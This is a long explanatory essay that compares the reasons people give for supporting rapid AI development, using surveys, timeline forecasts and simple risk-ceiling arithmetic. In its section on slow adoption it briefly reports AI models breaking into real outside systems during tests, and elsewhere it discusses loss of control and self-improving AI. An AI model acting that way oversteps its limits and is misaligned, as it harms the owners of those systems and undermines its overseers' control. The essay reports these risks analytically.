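# Why people support rapid AI development: the separate reasons and the risk each can justify

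## The reasons people give for wanting faster AI, and the terms needed to compare them

Support for rapid AI development is the view that companies and governments should build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) sooner rather than later. Supporters include software engineers, investors, politicians, and people with no stake in the industry who find its products useful. Their reasons differ, and many of them would be surprised by each other's.

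Imagine two supporters of rapid AI development, Anna and Ben. Anna writes software and thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people can, is a fantasy. She sees today's AI models as good tools and expects next year's to be better. Ben is sixty-eight and expects AGI within a few years. He hopes it will cure ageing in time to save him, though he admits that it might kill him instead. Both would vote against a law to slow AI down. But if they saw convincing proof that AGI was two years away, Ben would be delighted, while Anna would have to start thinking about dangers she had dismissed.

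### Effective accelerationism and its thirteen positions

The best-known movement for fast AI development is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos launched online in 2022. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and effort. Mother Jones described e/acc as a repudiation of effective altruism, and its fans as people who think that speeding up profit-driven innovation is both morally good and inevitable. In his statement of principles, the founder argued that markets and technology adapt to new conditions by themselves, and that heavy regulation slows progress by reducing the variety of things people try. According to a 2025 editorial in the journal Science, *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI*, adherents often give another reason,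 that stagnation is more dangerous than uncontrolled advance.

In December 2023, after Forbes had revealed the identity of e/acc's founder, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained that the movement had made itself loud by combining mutually exclusive positions under one label. He listed thirteen positions, counting variants separately. The table paraphrases them and groups them by the kind of reason they offer.

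| Kind of reason | Positions on Mowshowitz's list |
|---|---|
| AGI is far off or imaginary | AGI will never exist, so people are only building handy tools; AGI may come, but not soon, so the worrying can wait |
| Technology turns out well | Technology always works out for the best, so AI beyond human level will be good for people too; a gut feeling that technology is good and regulation bad |
| Stagnation | The alternative is decline, so even some chance of success justifies going fast |
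| Who holds power | The real danger is the wrong people ruling over others; humans will stay in charge of machines smarter than themselves, so what matters is which humans; every alternative to building AGI is tyranny, dystopia or impossible; any attempt to slow or steer AI, perhaps any regulation at all, would itself be tyranny |
| Longer life | AI is one's personal chance to live forever |
| Replacement | Human extinction is an acceptable outcome |
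| Status and loyalty | Siding with whoever has power in one's own circle; not believing any of it, but enjoying the provocation on Twitter |

Some of these reasons clearly contradict each other. For example, someone who thinks AGI will never exist can't also be counting on it to keep him alive, and a person who expects humans to stay in charge has no reason to rely on the founder's view that AI may replace them.

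Mowshowitz wrote this list as a critic. He thinks that advanced AI could well kill everyone, and no supporter would publicly describe their own position as "siding with power". He added that some positions are much more reasonable than others and that most people who adopt the label probably hold one of the reasonable ones, but he did not say how many people hold each. The list also has no separate entry for rivalry with China, which has since become one of the most common arguments against slowing down.

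Sorting real people into the table is harder than it looks. In one online exchange, a reader compared regulating AGI today to setting up a nuclear regulator in Victorian Britain. A second reader took this as a gut feeling that regulation is bad, because such a regulator would have held back the work that led to reactors. But the first reader meant that there were no reactors to inspect yet. That objection is about timing and fails if AGI is near, whereas someone with a gut feeling against regulation could still object.

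Katja Grace, who has led several large surveys of AI researchers, doubted in June 2026 that there is much of a movement for faster AI. She could think of very few notable members. People who work on AI safety also accept the points these members make in public, such as that AI could cure diseases or that technology has mostly been good, so those points can't be what the two sides disagree about. She also noticed e/acc alternating between saying that AI will be immensely powerful and ought to supplant humanity, and saying that AI will be so ordinary and slow that it is safe and would benefit from being sped up. Grace suspected that e/acc looks bigger than it is because it annoys its opponents, because trolls enjoy the role, and because journalists want someone to quote against the safety camp.

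Her evidence was mostly a documentary, some casual reading and conversations with about three members. People who answered her were split. One reported that the large e/acc meet-ups in London had stopped. Others thought that a great many people in technology never use the name but share the basic attitude that AI will probably be good and the risk is small. These observations can both be true, because people can stop using a label and still be persuaded by the reasons behind it.

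### AGI, misuse, loss of control and the other basic terms

Experts define AGI differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defined it as AI that is better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An AI that is brilliant at chemistry but can't fold laundry might meet Field's definition, but it wouldn't count as high-level machine intelligence. So two people who disagree about when AGI will come may just mean different things by the word. Superintelligence is a higher bar still, meaning AI far more capable than any person or organisation at nearly everything that matters.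 Anna's reason doesn't depend on reaching any of these levels, because she values mundane utility, the ordinary practical benefit that people get from AI tools.

The two main kinds of danger are misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that people use AI to do harm. For example, a terrorist group might use it to design a virus, or a dictator might use it to watch and control a population. In Grace and Sandkühler's survey, 73% of researchers thought that each of these examples deserved substantial or extreme concern. Loss of control means that AI systems act on aims of their own in ways people cannot stop or correct. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and conduct fit what its makers or humanity want. It is the main defence against loss of control but a poor one against misuse, since an AI that does exactly what its owner wants would also obey a dictator who owned it.

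The catastrophe probability, written p below and usually called P(doom) online, is the chance that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently removes humanity from control. Field cites estimates from two AI researchers, Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and Yann LeCun at effectively zero. Grace and colleagues put three versions of the question to separate groups and got medians of 5% or 10%. When asked about AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, 47% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%. The share rose to 51% when the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause, although the narrower event cannot be more likely. These numbers are rough impressions, so an argument that works at 5% but fails at 10% has weak support.

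### Wanting speed, opposing a slowdown and opposing regulation

People who say they are "for" AI can mean at least three things, and the reasons for one often don't support the others.

Opposing a slowdown doesn't require wanting AI to develop faster than it does now, since a person can find the present pace alarming and still think that slowing down would be worse. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 even leaders of companies at the frontier were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and that President Trump resisted because he feared China would gain an advantage. That fear is a reason to avoid falling behind China, but it would give him no reason to hurry if China slowed down too.

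People may oppose AI regulation because they distrust those who would write the rules, not because they want faster AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center poll of 5,119 US adults, found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively. At least 30% of the sample must therefore hold both views. Someone with both views could want AI to slow down and still vote against the agency meant to slow it. Someone could also want AI to advance quickly and still support safety rules for it.

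### The risk ceiling

To compare Anna's reason with Ben's, it helps to ask how much danger each could justify. Let S be the value of success, meaning the future in which AI goes ahead and no catastrophe follows, and let N be the value of not going ahead. Count a catastrophe as worth zero. Going ahead is then the better choice if

(1 − p) × S > N.

Solving for p gives the highest catastrophe probability at which the reason still favours going ahead. This is its risk ceiling:

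risk ceiling = 1 − N ÷ S.

Only the ratio matters, not the units. If success is worth no more than the alternative, the ceiling on acceptable risk is zero.

In an invented example, Ben scores success at 100, because it includes a cure for ageing, and a future without AGI at 40. His ceiling is 1 − 40 ÷ 100, or 60%. If he thinks p is 30%, going ahead is worth 70 to him against 40, so he goes ahead. Anna expects only better tools, so she scores success at 100 and a future without AGI at 99, which makes her ceiling 1%. Ben is more reckless, but he would still favour going ahead until his estimate of p reached 60%. Anna supports fast AI only because she thinks p is practically zero, and if she became convinced it was 2%, she should want to stop by her own scoring.

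So a reason can favour speed in two ways. It can raise the ceiling, by making success look better or the alternative worse, or it can give grounds for thinking that p is low. Field found signs of the second in a survey of 111 AI experts, where those who saw AI as a controllable tool also tended to want AGI sooner and to think that others overstate the catastrophic risks. On a five-point scale of agreement with the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", experts who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, and those who would never build it averaged 1.8. Of the whole sample, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. The sample is small, only about one in ten of those invited replied, and the causation could run either way, since people who want AGI soon may convince themselves that it is safe.

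One of the rule's two unstated choices is to value catastrophe at zero. Someone who would be content for AI to replace humanity gives that outcome some value C, and the ceiling on acceptable risk becomes (S − N) ÷ (S − C). If C is at least as large as N, no level of risk is too high for them.

The other choice is what "not going ahead" means, and it matters to far more people. Ben's score of 40 was for a future in which AGI never comes. Suppose instead that the alternative is to build it ten years later, with more alignment work done and the catastrophe probability down to 8%. Ben may not live that long, so he could lose a great deal by waiting. His daughter can wait, and she scores a success ten years late at 95 instead of 100, which makes waiting worth 0.92 × 95, or 87.4. Her ceiling for going ahead now is therefore 12.6%. Even if she shares all her father's hopes and agrees with him that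 p is 30% today, she should want to wait. Many arguments for speed compare AI now with no AI ever, when the actual proposal is a delay.

### How many people want more speed

Many AI researchers wanted faster progress when a large number of them were last asked, in October 2023. That was less than a year after ChatGPT came out, so the answers are dated. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues, though not everyone saw every question. They asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 39% chose faster progress (23% somewhat faster, 16% much faster), 35% chose slower (30% somewhat, 5% much), and 27% preferred the current speed. These figures total 101% because of rounding. Respondents were also told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.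 This rules out rivalry between countries or companies as a reason for speed, so a researcher who wanted faster progress only because of competition with China would have had no reason to choose "faster".

Few Americans think AI is advancing too slowly. When Gottfried and colleagues asked about its pace in February 2026, 2% said "too slowly", 63% said "too quickly", 19% said it was about right and 16% weren't sure. YouGov found 1% for "too slowly" in a poll that ended on June 1. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reported 6% among registered voters in January, though the question was about the use of AI rather than its development. The highest figure, 8%, comes from a late September poll of 2,140 adults reported in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In that poll, 64% said "too quickly", including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

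The 39% of researchers and the 2% of the public were answering different questions. Researchers were asked what future pace would be best for humanity, while the public was asked whether AI is moving too fast now. The surveys were also more than two years apart, and AI progressed rapidly in that time. Wording is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it can change answers a lot. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll that asked voters to choose between a careful approach that manages the risks and rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China". Two in ten chose rapid advancement, but the question had given them a reason to, and the pollsters reported no middle answer.

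Fear of extinction is not the main reason for the public's caution. In the YouGov poll, 65% said that AI was advancing too quickly, but only 22% agreed that if anybody builds a superintelligence everyone on Earth will die, and half disagreed. Many of the same people accept much of what accelerationists say about the benefits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on a September survey in which most Americans thought that AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs and that the United States must develop it faster than China. Respondents still preferred to slow development down, though very few wanted to stop it completely.

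## Whether human-level AI is near

Anna, Ben and Carla are invented supporters of rapid AI development who want AI companies to keep going at full speed for different reasons. Anna thinks AGI will never come, Ben thinks it is close, and Carla thinks it is possible but probably more than a decade away, so its dangers can wait. Each relies on a premise that they rarely state.

### Three beliefs about AGI and the premises they leave out

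Anna argues that AI short of human level is a tool like any other, so if AI never gets further than that, slowing it down delays good tools and prevents nothing. She assumes, without saying so, that AI must match people at nearly everything before it can do catastrophic harm, but an AI that is very bad at running a shop could still help someone design a virus.

Some people in Anna's camp say that AGI is a meaningless idea rather than an impossible one, which gives them even less reassurance. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), a talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Tyler Cowen said he wasn't convinced that the concept was well defined, but that he completely accepted the idea of very powerful AI. He sees a continuum with no particular point at which AGI begins. Someone can share his doubt about the term and still worry about the more powerful AI further along that continuum.

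Carla argues that nobody can usefully prepare for machines that don't exist yet, so companies should build quickly now and deal with the dangers when they become apparent. This works only if the warning comes early enough, the safety work is quick enough, and governments and companies act on the warning. Carla also faces a problem that Anna doesn't, because faster AI progress brings AGI sooner and so shortens the time her plan depends on.

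Ben expects AGI soon and wants its benefits even sooner. But if AGI is near, its danger is near too, so to justify rapid development he also has to argue that the probability of catastrophe is below the highest he would accept, and that waiting wouldn't reduce it enough to be worth the delay. People who share his forecast often reject his conclusion. For example, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted that "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026, according to MIT Technology Review Insights' *The road to artificial general intelligence* (2025). In 2026 he called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

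### AI as normal technology

The best case that AI will change the world slowly comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they treat AI as important, comparing it to electricity, but they think a better model has little effect until people have done several slower jobs.

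They separate invention, application and adoption. Invention means developing new AI methods, such as large language models. Application means turning a method into a product people can use, such as a coding assistant. Adoption means people and firms take up the product, and they get its full benefits only once they have rearranged their work around it. Invention can be fast while adoption takes decades. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners gained little by adding electric power to factories designed for steam. The gains came when they redesigned the whole factory around the production line.

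Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in AI. They cite a study that found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. In a September 2025 newsletter guide to their essay, they added that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day.

They reason similarly about danger, arguing that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not when researchers develop it, which gives governments and firms many chances to step in. They call the usual description of superintelligence incoherent because people with better AI tools become more capable too. They also think keeping AI under control isn't particularly hard.

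None of this supports faster AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor want rules for high-stakes uses of AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of a July keynote, Narayanan strongly disagreed with people who want a race to AGI. He thinks no lab milestone will suddenly produce AI's economic gains. If he's right, reaching AGI a year earlier is worth much less than Ben thinks.

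Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that the essay barely discussed recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. He also saw no reason to believe its claim that trained people are already close to the limit of what is possible at forecasting elections, since evolution never selected humans for winning forecasting contests. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant trained people with good tools, not unaided brains, and that self-improvement can't remove obstacles outside the lab. A new drug, for example, still has to go through years of clinical trials.

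They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. By July 2026 the exception was in the main text, where Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement.

The argument from slow adoption applies much better to benefits than to harms. A hospital has to approve a tool, buy it and train its staff before patients benefit, but a criminal can skip most of those steps. Some harms can also occur without any customer using the AI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests.

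### What AI could and couldn't do by late 2026

In his July keynote, Narayanan said that, with a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics, language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" in which a scientist connects ideas that look unrelated. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. By his own account, which Mowshowitz quoted, Alpöge guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

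Narayanan had also said that AI does best when its answers are easy to verify, as a computer-checked proof is. So the proof doesn't refute his framework, but "nowhere close" was too strong. If AI can only rearrange what people already know, it is hard to explain how it settled a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for more than 160 years.

AI did less well at ordinary research. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and published the results on November 17 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* On every task, all six models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

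These failures come at a much higher level of performance than those of a year earlier. In October 2025 the best AI agent did acceptable work on only 2.5% of a set of freelance projects, as Jones reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (2025). The two tests are too different to compare their scores directly, but the results make it hard to conclude that progress has stalled.

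Whether such models count as AGI depends on the definition. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, and called the new Claude "almost" AGI. He pointed out that this definition leaves out most actual jobs. Field's stricter definition requires AI to beat the best human scientists at research. Claude may meet it in parts of mathematics, but Epoch's results suggest that it falls short elsewhere.

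Evidence about AI research itself matters more for estimating when human-level AI will arrive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and reported on November 5 that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to The Indian Express, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers still ran the process.

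Some people doubted the finding. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), by an author who works at OpenAI, reported complaints that Anthropic had redacted too much of the data and that the company's fast-growing spending on computing power might explain the gains. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Even if METR is right, a doubling of speed is not yet a runaway process. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam calculated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he added that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

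### Current forecasts of AGI

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers put the chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Many people still quote the 2047 date, but the researchers hadn't seen any of the progress described above when they answered.

A newer panel gives a similar date for a less demanding milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happens. After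 accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen by 2100, AGI becomes more likely than not sometime between 2050 and 2065.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects AGI far sooner, but it has revised its forecast twice in a year. In February 2026 its forecasters moved AGI back to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). In November, largely because of METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, rather than for companies to hurry.

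Recent track records at least slightly favour the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In the institute's own survey, for example, experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person three to four hours. METR measured a model at three hours and six minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed.

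Eighteen months of short-range forecasts make it hard to defend a plan that works only if AGI is decades away, though they can't settle whether AGI will come in 2028 or 2055.

### Worrying about it later

Narayanan and Kapoor give a careful version of Carla's argument. They say that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it made sense to prepare for an industrial world but would have been futile to try to predict computers. Similarly, they argue, people will be better placed to prepare for whatever follows advanced AI once it exists. They have a point, since safety researchers who start too early may study the wrong kind of machine. But some preparation, such as training inspectors or passing laws, depends much less on how the machines turn out.

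How safe it is to wait depends on how long before AGI the warning comes and how long the safety work takes. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the work takes ten years, and the probability of catastrophe is 4% if people finish it in time and 20% if they don't. Carla thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives in 5 years, a 40% chance that it takes 15 and a 40% chance that it takes 30.

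| Plan | Chance that AGI arrives before the work is done | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 20% | 7.2% |
| Wait for a warning 12 years ahead (or start now if AGI is closer than that) | 20% | 7.2% |
| Wait for a warning 3 years ahead | 100% | 20% |
| Start now, but speed up AI so that it arrives in 3, 9 or 18 years | 60% | 13.6% |
| Speed up AI in the same way and cut the safety work to 6 years | 20% | 7.2% |

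If Carla starts now, her risk is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 4%, or 7.2%, because she is too late only if AGI comes in five years. If she waits for a warning that comes twelve years before AGI, she loses nothing. But if the warning comes only three years before, she is always too late, even if AGI is thirty years away.

In the last two rows, faster AI nearly doubles the risk unless safety work speeds up too. AI could help speed up safety research, but that won't happen automatically.

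Recent warnings have come late. Less than three months before METR's report, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's figures implied. Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected it either. He added that people who looked only at released models could still have argued that the pace hadn't changed much, because the clearest evidence came from models Anthropic was using internally. Official reporting is slower still. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained that they had started publishing updates between annual reports because a single yearly report could no longer keep up.

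A warning also helps only if people act on it. Carla's plan assumes that everyone who matters will agree that the time to act has come. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, joined President Trump in opposing it.

### How much risk each belief can justify

Anna never has to check whether the risk exceeds her 1% ceiling, because she doesn't expect AGI. But if AGI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, even a 5% chance that it is coming would put her at that ceiling. She could reply that AGI would also bring benefits she hasn't counted, which would raise the ceiling. But then she would be supporting speed for Ben's reason, and she would have to take his risks seriously too.

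Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of calculation altogether in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The estimates are certainly poor, but a government that leaves AI alone because it lacks a better estimate is still accepting whatever the risk turns out to be.

Carla's belief about when human-level AI will arrive gives her grounds for thinking the risk will be low, but it doesn't raise her ceiling. Those grounds disappear if nobody does the work in time. With a ceiling of 10%, she could accept the 7.2% risk in the example if the work started today, but not the 20% risk if it waited for a late alarm.

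Being right that AGI is near wouldn't raise Ben's ceiling of 60% either. The date matters to him mostly because he is sixty-eight.

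## The usefulness of today's AI tools

Anna wants fast AI development because AI tools help her now, better ones would help her more, and each month of delay is a month without them. If a coding assistant that would have saved her five hours in March arrives in April instead, she doesn't get those hours back.

A slowdown wouldn't take away the tools people already have, so it is easy to overstate this loss. Suppose AI tools are worth $1,500 a year to Anna today, and progress adds another $1,500 to their yearly value every year for ten years. If governments delay that progress by one year, she still gets the original $1,500 a year, but she loses $1,500 of the added value in each of the ten years. Her total loss is $15,000, or $1,250 for each month of delay.

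### What the tools are worth to their users

Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so sales figures miss most of the benefit. Economists instead measure the benefit by consumer surplus, the most that users would pay for something minus what they do pay. Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot that costs $20 has a surplus of $30.

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated this surplus by offering 1,908 American users a random sum between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools for a month in March 2026. From the share who refused at each price, they calculated that the average user would want $124.50 to do so. For about 115 million adult users, that comes to $172 billion a year. By comparison, they estimated that consumers worldwide spent about $14 billion on these tools in 2025.

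The typical user values chatbots much less than the average suggests. Half of users would give up every chatbot for a month in exchange for about $11, while 12% turned down $500. A minority of enthusiasts like Anna therefore accounts for most of the total value.

The offers were also hypothetical, and each person imagined giving up AI alone. A student might want $100 to stop using AI while her classmates keep it, but lose very little if the whole class stopped. The estimate still counts her $100 as a benefit, and it leaves out effects on other people, good or bad.

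For Anna's argument, the growth in the surplus matters more than its size. It rose by $56 billion a year between July 2025 and March 2026. About $31 billion of that came from existing users valuing the tools more, about $19 billion from new users, and the rest from the two combined. By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, but the value per user had fallen slightly since March. New users may value AI less than early ones did, which would lower the average. But although companies released better models between March and July, all of the measured growth in that period came from more people using AI.

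### Benefits at work, in medicine and at school

Controlled studies of office work mostly find gains from AI tools. In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 professionals and let a random half use ChatGPT. That half took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% better. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. The assistant helped agents resolve 15% more problems per hour. Inexperienced agents gained the most, and the best agents gained very little.

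In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers were doing in their own projects. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown may well have disappeared. But the programmers' misjudgment of their own speed is still a reason to be careful with surveys such as the one by Gottfried and colleagues, in which 30% of US adults said chatbots help their productivity and 5% said they hurt it.

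A Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026 turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises, in which a doctor or an AI system had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports that the AI got 83% right, while generalist doctors got 36% with reference materials and 22% without. On 325 emergency department cases, which included more common conditions, the AI scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

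UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that specialists or teams usually handle cases as hard as the first set, and that the study didn't compare the AI with them. These doctors would probably have narrowed the gap. The emergency results may matter more, since many patients see only a generalist. But these too were simulations, and a frightened patient who forgets symptoms is harder to diagnose than a written case. Microsoft plans to try the system alongside ordinary care in a Boston hospital.

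In education, the benefit depends on how students use the tool. A Stanford review in November 2026 found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice problems than when it did their work for them, though neither use helped consistently. Only ten of the studies took place in American schools.

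Straight Arrow's *Is AI helping students learn* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey that shows how the harm can arise. One group practised maths with a textbook, another with an ordinary chatbot, and a third with an AI tutor that gave hints but not answers. The chatbot group scored 48% higher than the textbook group during practice, but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. The tutor group scored 127% higher than the textbook group during practice, but about the same on the exam. Both AI tools used the same model, GPT-4, so better design prevented the harm without any advance in the model.

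Something similar seems to happen outside experiments. After ChatGPT came out, students on an American maths platform spent less time on written problems, which they could paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. Their supervised test results then got worse on written problems relative to graph problems, as EdexLive's *Stanford University review questions AI's role in student learning* reports. Consumer surplus can't measure this kind of harm, because a student who thinks the chatbot is teaching her will value it highly.

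### The costs, and the heavy users who expect harm

AI can harm people who never use it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations AI affects most, such as software engineering and customer service, fell 16% between 2022 and 2025, while experienced workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) reports that the economists who found this decline attributed it to AI, but that a later study led by Morgan Frank found hiring for such jobs was weakening before ChatGPT existed. It is therefore uncertain how much of the decline AI caused. If a young programmer who can't find work uses ChatGPT, the surplus figures include only the benefit they get from it, not any harm AI did to their job prospects.

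Users also report personal downsides. In the Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 11% of adults said chatbots hurt their creativity, though 21% said they helped it. Far more adults, 71%, expected AI to make their personal information less secure, while only 3% expected it to make that information more secure.

Young adults use chatbots the most, but they aren't the most enthusiastic about AI. In the same survey, 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. Yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those 50 and over. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier, and that 75% of them expected it to reduce the number of jobs.

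These are averages for whole age groups, so the heaviest young users could still be more hopeful than their peers. But a person can sensibly use a tool every day and want its development to slow down. An illustrator might use AI because her competitors do, and wish none of them had it. Counting all users as supporters of rapid development would misclassify her.

### Spreading AI and advancing the frontier

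The main weakness of Anna's argument is that much of what she wants doesn't require faster progress at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Companies advance the frontier when they train a model that can do things no earlier model could. They spread AI when they make existing abilities cheaper, build them into better products or bring them to more people. The Turkish tutor is an example of spreading AI, and so is the planned hospital trial, since Microsoft's system did well with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Patients next need evidence that the system works on real people, which a smarter model wouldn't supply.

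Existing abilities are also getting cheaper quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. At the 13-fold rate, a task that costs $10 today would cost 77 cents in a year and 6 cents in two.

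The price of useful work probably falls more slowly than benchmark costs. One reader of the summary pointed out that real work also involves failed attempts and a person who checks the result, and another noted that AI companies have been selling at a loss. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* adds that cheaper abilities don't guarantee lower prices for users or wider access. The decline in benchmark costs also slows with time after models first gain an ability, from about 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year after two years. But at the slower rate, the $10 task would still cost about $2 after one year, even if the best models didn't improve.

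Supporters of rapid development reply that cheap models depend on frontier ones. GPT-5.6 Luna was a new model, not o3 sold at a lower price, and developers often train small models on the output of large ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best freely downloadable models that run on a home computer's graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier. If the frontier stopped moving, those models would catch up, and their developers would then have no better models to copy. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, sees frontier models becoming smarter and, at the same time, cheaper to run at any given level of performance.

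The strength of this reply depends on the kind of slowdown. A ban on training any new model would stop much of the fall in cost, while a limit on models' capabilities would still let companies produce today's best abilities for less money. But such a limit would be hard to enforce, because a technique that makes an ability cheaper usually also lets a company build a more capable model for the same money.

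Supporters have a stronger case when they say that harder tasks need stronger models. On Microsoft's difficult cases, GPT-5 working alone was right 79% of the time, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash was right only 46% of the time. Microsoft closed part of that gap without a stronger model, by having several copies of Gemini question each other, which raised its score to nearly 69%. But Epoch AI's test on its own work showed that some tasks are beyond today's models, and making those models cheaper won't change that.

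So Anna has a reason to want better models, but a weaker one to want them developed quickly. The cost of training frontier models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Hindustan Times, and a chip training next year's model can't run today's models at the same time.

### How much risk everyday benefits can justify

Everyday benefits easily justify ordinary product risks. A chatbot will sometimes give bad medical advice or leak a private conversation, just as a useful drug harms some of the people who take it. Such harms can be serious, but the company can fix or withdraw the product and courts can make it pay the victims, neither of which is possible after a catastrophe that kills everyone.

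The $15,000 that Anna would lose from a one-year delay implies a rough limit on the catastrophic risk she should accept to avoid it. US government agencies typically value preventing one death at $10 million or more when they judge safety rules. At $10 million, avoiding a 0.15% chance of dying is worth $15,000, so Anna should accept the delay if it would lower the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.15 percentage points. For the median user, who values the tools at $11 a month, the same calculation gives about 0.014 points. Neither figure includes what people would pay to keep their children alive.

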